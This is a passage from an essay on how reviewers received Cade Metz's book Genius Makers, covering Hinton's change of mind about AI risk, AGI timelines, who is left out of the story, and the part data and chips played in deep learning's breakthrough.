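One argument against the comparison is that the human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so believers did not have to assume anything supernatural, only that engineers could eventually match it. They also tested their ideas publicly, in ways that could fail, as when AlphaGo risked losing in Seoul. And in the summer of 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a network trained on enormous amounts of text, which some researchers at OpenAI and Google saw as a possible path to AGI.

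Hinton, Metz's main character, is another difficulty for the comparison. His long commitment to neural networks could have passed for faith too, and he was right, though other scientists have been just as stubborn about ideas that failed. Levine's remark explains well why people worked on AGI before they knew how to build it, but it gives no reason to think they were wrong.

### Hinton's change of mind and the shorter timelines

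Hinton was already worried about AI before the book came out, but mostly about what people would do with it. Mallaby describes him telling the philosopher Nick Bostrom, at the Royal Society in London, that he expected AI to be used as a weapon against ordinary people. When Bostrom asked why he carried on, Hinton replied, in The Wire's retelling, that the prospect of discovery was "simply too sweet". His answer echoed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's explanation for building the atomic bomb.

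In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google and explained why in an interview with Metz for The New York Times. He wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He still feared misuse, including floods of fake images and text, but he had also come to take the danger from AI itself seriously. He told Metz that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Metz added that Hinton had stopped using Oppenheimer's line.

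Hassabis and Altman have moved in the same direction since the book. In the book, Hassabis allowed that AGI might take the rest of the century, but by 2025 he was talking about five to ten years. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Both men run or have run companies that benefit when investors and recruits think AGI is close, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. This concern applies less to Hinton, who had left his job at Google before he made his forecasts.

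## How did reviewers receive the book, and where do they disagree?

Most reviews of *Genius Makers* appeared in March and April 2021, and nearly all recommend the book. Reviewers like Metz's access to the people involved, his portraits of them and his readable prose. They complain mostly about what he left out or declined to judge.

The quotations on the publisher's page make the reception look warmer than it was. The page quotes Thornhill's Financial Times review on Metz's "extensive access and meticulous research" but omits his complaint, two sentences later, that Metz hardly explores some of the most contentious issues in the depth they deserve. It also quotes Chace's Forbes review on "a ringside seat" at a pivotal episode in history as if the phrase described the book, but in the version of the review on Chace's own website, the phrase describes Metz's job.

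### Access and character

Craig Smith (2021), in the Washington Post's *Book World*, divides books on AI into the explanatory and the exclamatory, and says few of either kind introduce the people who created the field. In the extracts collected by Book Marks, Smith praises Metz for introducing them and for showing how much scientific discovery depends on luck. Kirkus, a trade magazine that reviews books before publication, gave *Genius Makers* a starred review and called it a "must-read".

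Gilbey expects future researchers to treat Metz's interviews as "a seam of pure gold". He had met at least four of the people in the book, recognized them in Metz's portraits, and concluded that the rest was probably just as accurate. This check is useful but limited, since Metz's list of players has 61 names by the book blogger Mal Warwick's count, and a writer can capture someone's manner and still get a negotiation wrong.

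Lukas Biewald, who has sold software to machine learning companies for years, told Metz on Gradient Dissent that the book's details seemed accurate to him, except that he could not quite believe Google and Baidu had bid against each other at set times for Hinton's company. Metz replied that the story was "100% true" and that many people directly involved had confirmed it. He added that the price was one of the hardest facts to establish.

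Fallows was in a delicate position because he was reviewing two books by New York Times reporters in The New York Times, Metz's and Kevin Roose's *Futureproof*, a guide to living with automation. He tells readers where both authors work. Sales copy for the paperback lists "nice support from his editors and colleagues at NYT" among the reasons to stock Metz's book. Neither the shared employer nor the sales copy shows that the paper influenced the review, which mostly describes the two books and credits each with suggesting the right questions to ask about AI. Readers who want a firmer verdict from outside Metz's paper can find one in Thornhill's review.

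How much readers learned from the book depended on how close they had been to the events it describes. Chace warns that people who followed the events closely might not learn much. Mueller-Freitag, who co-founded a company with one of Hinton's former doctoral students, also found few revelations for people in the field, though he praises Metz for avoiding hyperbole. Jagannathan had worked in AI for four decades, mostly on the symbolic side, and had followed deep learning for five years, but he writes in 3M's review that he had been "completely unaware" of how the change to deep learning came about.

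### How much technology does a reader need?

Chace is slightly disappointed that Metz does not try harder to explain how the technology works. Metz echoes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that if he could explain his work to a layperson, it would not have been worth a Nobel Prize. Chace answers that Feynman also said people who can't explain something in simple terms haven't really understood it.

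Metz's stated aim of writing about the people and not the technology is only a partial answer to the criticism. His story depends on whether neural networks work, so a reader who doesn't know why they disappointed people in the 1970s and succeeded in 2012 cannot tell whether Hinton had good judgment or was just stubborn.

Other reviewers were satisfied with the technical explanations. Stern, who describes himself in The Christian Science Monitor as not very knowledgeable about technology, thinks Metz translates the jargon perfectly. Biewald, who knows the subject, found the technical detail accurate, though there was more of it than he would have put in a book for a mass audience. The Los Angeles Times reviewer thinks Metz explains just enough, and recommends Steven Shwartz's *Evil Robots, Killer Computers, and Other Myths* to readers who want more. Metz told Biewald that it was very difficult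 to find a middle course between writing for specialists and writing for general readers.

Some reviewers unintentionally support Chace's view. Fallows describes neural networks as computer circuits, although they are software in nearly all the systems Metz covers. Warwick admits that even after dozens of books on AI, he understands only the most superficial aspects of how it works.

### Who is missing

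Smith writes that "people are left out, and contributions are overlooked," but adds that this will bother only those who already know the story. That is a weak excuse, because readers who don't know the story can't see what is missing and are the most likely to come away with a wrong idea of who did what.

When Biewald asked who had received too little credit, Metz named Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher who has long complained of being overlooked. Metz does write about him, though Biewald thought he did not come across well. Metz explained that the other researchers owed much of their fame to the giant companies behind them, which are good at "driving narratives". His own book was also likely to give the most space to researchers who joined such companies, because he set out to tell how AI came to Google and Facebook. In his defense, a story can follow only so many people,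 and no cutoff would satisfy everyone. As he told Biewald, AlexNet built on LeCun's work, and LeCun had built on the work of many others.

The book's main figures are also men. Warwick names seven central figures (Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Krizhevsky, LeCun, Andrew Ng and Sutskever), and Victor Norman (2022), in Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith, lists twelve of the people Metz portrays. Neither list includes a woman. Kirkus refers to "scores of brilliant men (mostly)".

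The New York Times faced the same complaint in December 2023, when it published a list of twelve people behind the modern AI movement, all of them men. J. Edward Moreno, not Metz, wrote the article. The podcast host Jasmine Moradi started a petition addressed to Moreno, *We Demand The New York Times to Update the AI Influencers List*. VentureBeat objected most to the absence of Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, from a list that included the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman. Brookings' *Recognizing the (un)Hidden Figures in AI* opened with the same complaint in March 2025.

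Metz does better than that list, since Gebru, Mitchell, Buolamwini and Raji all have substantial roles in his account, though mainly as critics of systems built by mostly male teams. Li's case is different because Hinton's students could not have trained AlexNet without her dataset of photographs.

### Diversity, energy and ethics

Thornhill, in the Financial Times, wanted Metz to go further on the shortage of women and Black researchers. He says Metz reports the complaints of Gebru and Mitchell but does not fully spell out the consequences. This is his least convincing criticism, because Metz does connect the makeup of Clarifai's staff to the faulty data they chose, and the Los Angeles Times reviewer took that argument from the book. Gilbey also thinks Metz explains clearly how racist results came about. Stern, closer to Thornhill, finds Metz less interested in ethics than in how researchers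 got to the present. The disagreement is partly about proportion, because Metz covers most of these problems in one of the book's four parts.

Thornhill's point about energy has aged better. He says Metz does not press researchers on the "voracious energy consumption" of their models, a subject the other reviewers ignored. By 2024, technology companies wanted data centers so urgently that they had started leasing entire nuclear power plants, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

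Norman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, thinks many of the researchers in the book seem to care very little about the harm their work might do and to want only fame and fortune. He wonders whether computer scientists should have to take ethics training, as professional engineers do. Metz spoke of the researchers more kindly on Gradient Dissent, calling them "very idealistic" and saying they had run into corporate and government forces much bigger than themselves.

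If Metz is right, training individuals will not help much. Gebru knew more about AI ethics than almost anyone at Google, and she lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the subject. Gilbey likewise doubts that people who refuse military work can change the industry's direction by themselves. Norman also asks whether the law should require independent evaluators to check AI systems for discrimination. That idea fits Metz's evidence better because it does not depend on an employer's goodwill.

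### What does Metz think about AGI?

Reviewers disagree about Metz's own views on AI. Thornhill says he leaves the ambition to build AGI "largely unchallenged". The Los Angeles Times reviewer says he clearly sides with people who think AGI may not come for a long time, if ever. Chace says Metz never gives his own assessment of how far AI has advanced, and wishes he had.

Kirkus adds a fourth reading, or perhaps a joke. Its reviewer writes that many books proclaim true AI to be on the horizon, and that this one makes a convincing case that it is "…on the horizon". Metz evidently had this review in mind when he told Biewald that one reviewer thought he was arguing for the possibility of AGI. But the same reviewer says that today's neural networks don't think, and that an unbeatable chess program can't play *Jeopardy!*

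Metz was more open in conversation. On March 31, 2021, two weeks after publication, he discussed the book with Daniela Hernandez of The Wall Street Journal at an online event of the Computer History Museum. *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021), the museum's account of the talk, reports his view that machines were "not even close" to humanlike general intelligence. In his view, they could learn particular skills, such as recognizing faces, but that is very different from reasoning, and even small children handle uncertainty better. The wording is Hackford's paraphrase, but it matches what Metz told Biewald. He asked how anyone could extrapolate from a machine that plays Go to one that does everything a brain can, and said that inflated claims were misleading the public and that nobody knows what the future holds.

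Metz doubted that AGI was near, did not rule it out, and tried to keep his opinion out of the book. The Los Angeles Times reviewer guessed that opinion correctly, and Chace is right that Metz doesn't state it. Thornhill also has a point, because a book can present both camps fairly without questioning them hard. Metz told Biewald that believers find it difficult to describe how they would get to AGI, which is the kind of challenge Thornhill found lacking in the book.

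Metz's decision not to give a verdict probably looks better now than a verdict would have. Biewald remembers the book ending with Hinton wondering why anyone would want a vacuum cleaner with general intelligence. Two years after the book came out, Hinton was warning that machines might soon be smarter than people.

### Mavericks, data and chips

Gilbey questions the word "mavericks" in the subtitle, because several major innovators were good bargainers more than rebels. They refused to leave their universities and used their market value to negotiate their own terms, and technology companies responded by opening laboratories near them.

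A larger objection is that mavericks could not have succeeded without other people's data and machines. Understanding AI, which cites Metz's book, gives Hinton only a third of the credit for the 2012 breakthrough. Another third goes to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which in 2006 released CUDA, software that lets graphics chips do other kinds of calculation. Investors disliked the expense, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent by the end of 2008. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. He then asked Nvidia for a free graphics card, and the company refused.

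The remaining third goes to Li. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images for ImageNet. Paying workers through Amazon's online marketplace cut that to two years, with three people checking each of the 14 million pictures.

Comparing AlexNet with LeCun's earlier work shows how much the data and chips mattered. In 1998 he described a network with seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet had a similar design and only one more layer, but a thousand times as many adjustable numbers. LeCun could not have trained nearly that many with the chips and pictures of the 1990s.

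Metz does cover hardware, including Google's order for 40,000 graphics processors. But someone still had to recognize how the data and chips could be used. The winners of the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, used a different method and barely improved on earlier results. The breakthrough came in 2012 rather than 1998 because of the data and chips, and it came from Toronto because of Hinton's long commitment to neural networks.

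Institutions get less attention in such stories. Digitopoly's August 2026 review of Mallaby's book points out that he leaves out the half a million dollars the US National Science Foundation gave Li in 2009, when nobody else would. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research up to 2021, attributes the field's most dramatic progress largely to outsiders who set its agenda and its narrow, formal tests. The ImageNet contest was one such test, and it helped Hinton because skeptics could not argue with the score. The same study blames these tests for a "monoculture" in which researchers pursue only ever-larger deep learning models. A young researcher with an unfashionable idea might now find it as hard to get a hearing as Hinton once did.

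Scholars and commentators have since grown warier of stories about great individuals. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a collection of work by historians, avoids focusing on "a relatively small set of elite academic pursuits". After Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, a commentary in Fortune (2024) agreed that he deserved it but complained that the "myth of the lone genius" hides earlier contributors.

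The Wire praises Mallaby's newer biography of Hassabis for keeping safety prominent throughout. Metz's book remains useful as a source for what people did and said, much as Gilbey predicted. Understanding AI relies on Li's memoir for the making of ImageNet, but on Metz for the scene in Florence in October 2012, when LeCun stood up after Krizhevsky's talk and called AlexNet a turning point in the history of computer vision.
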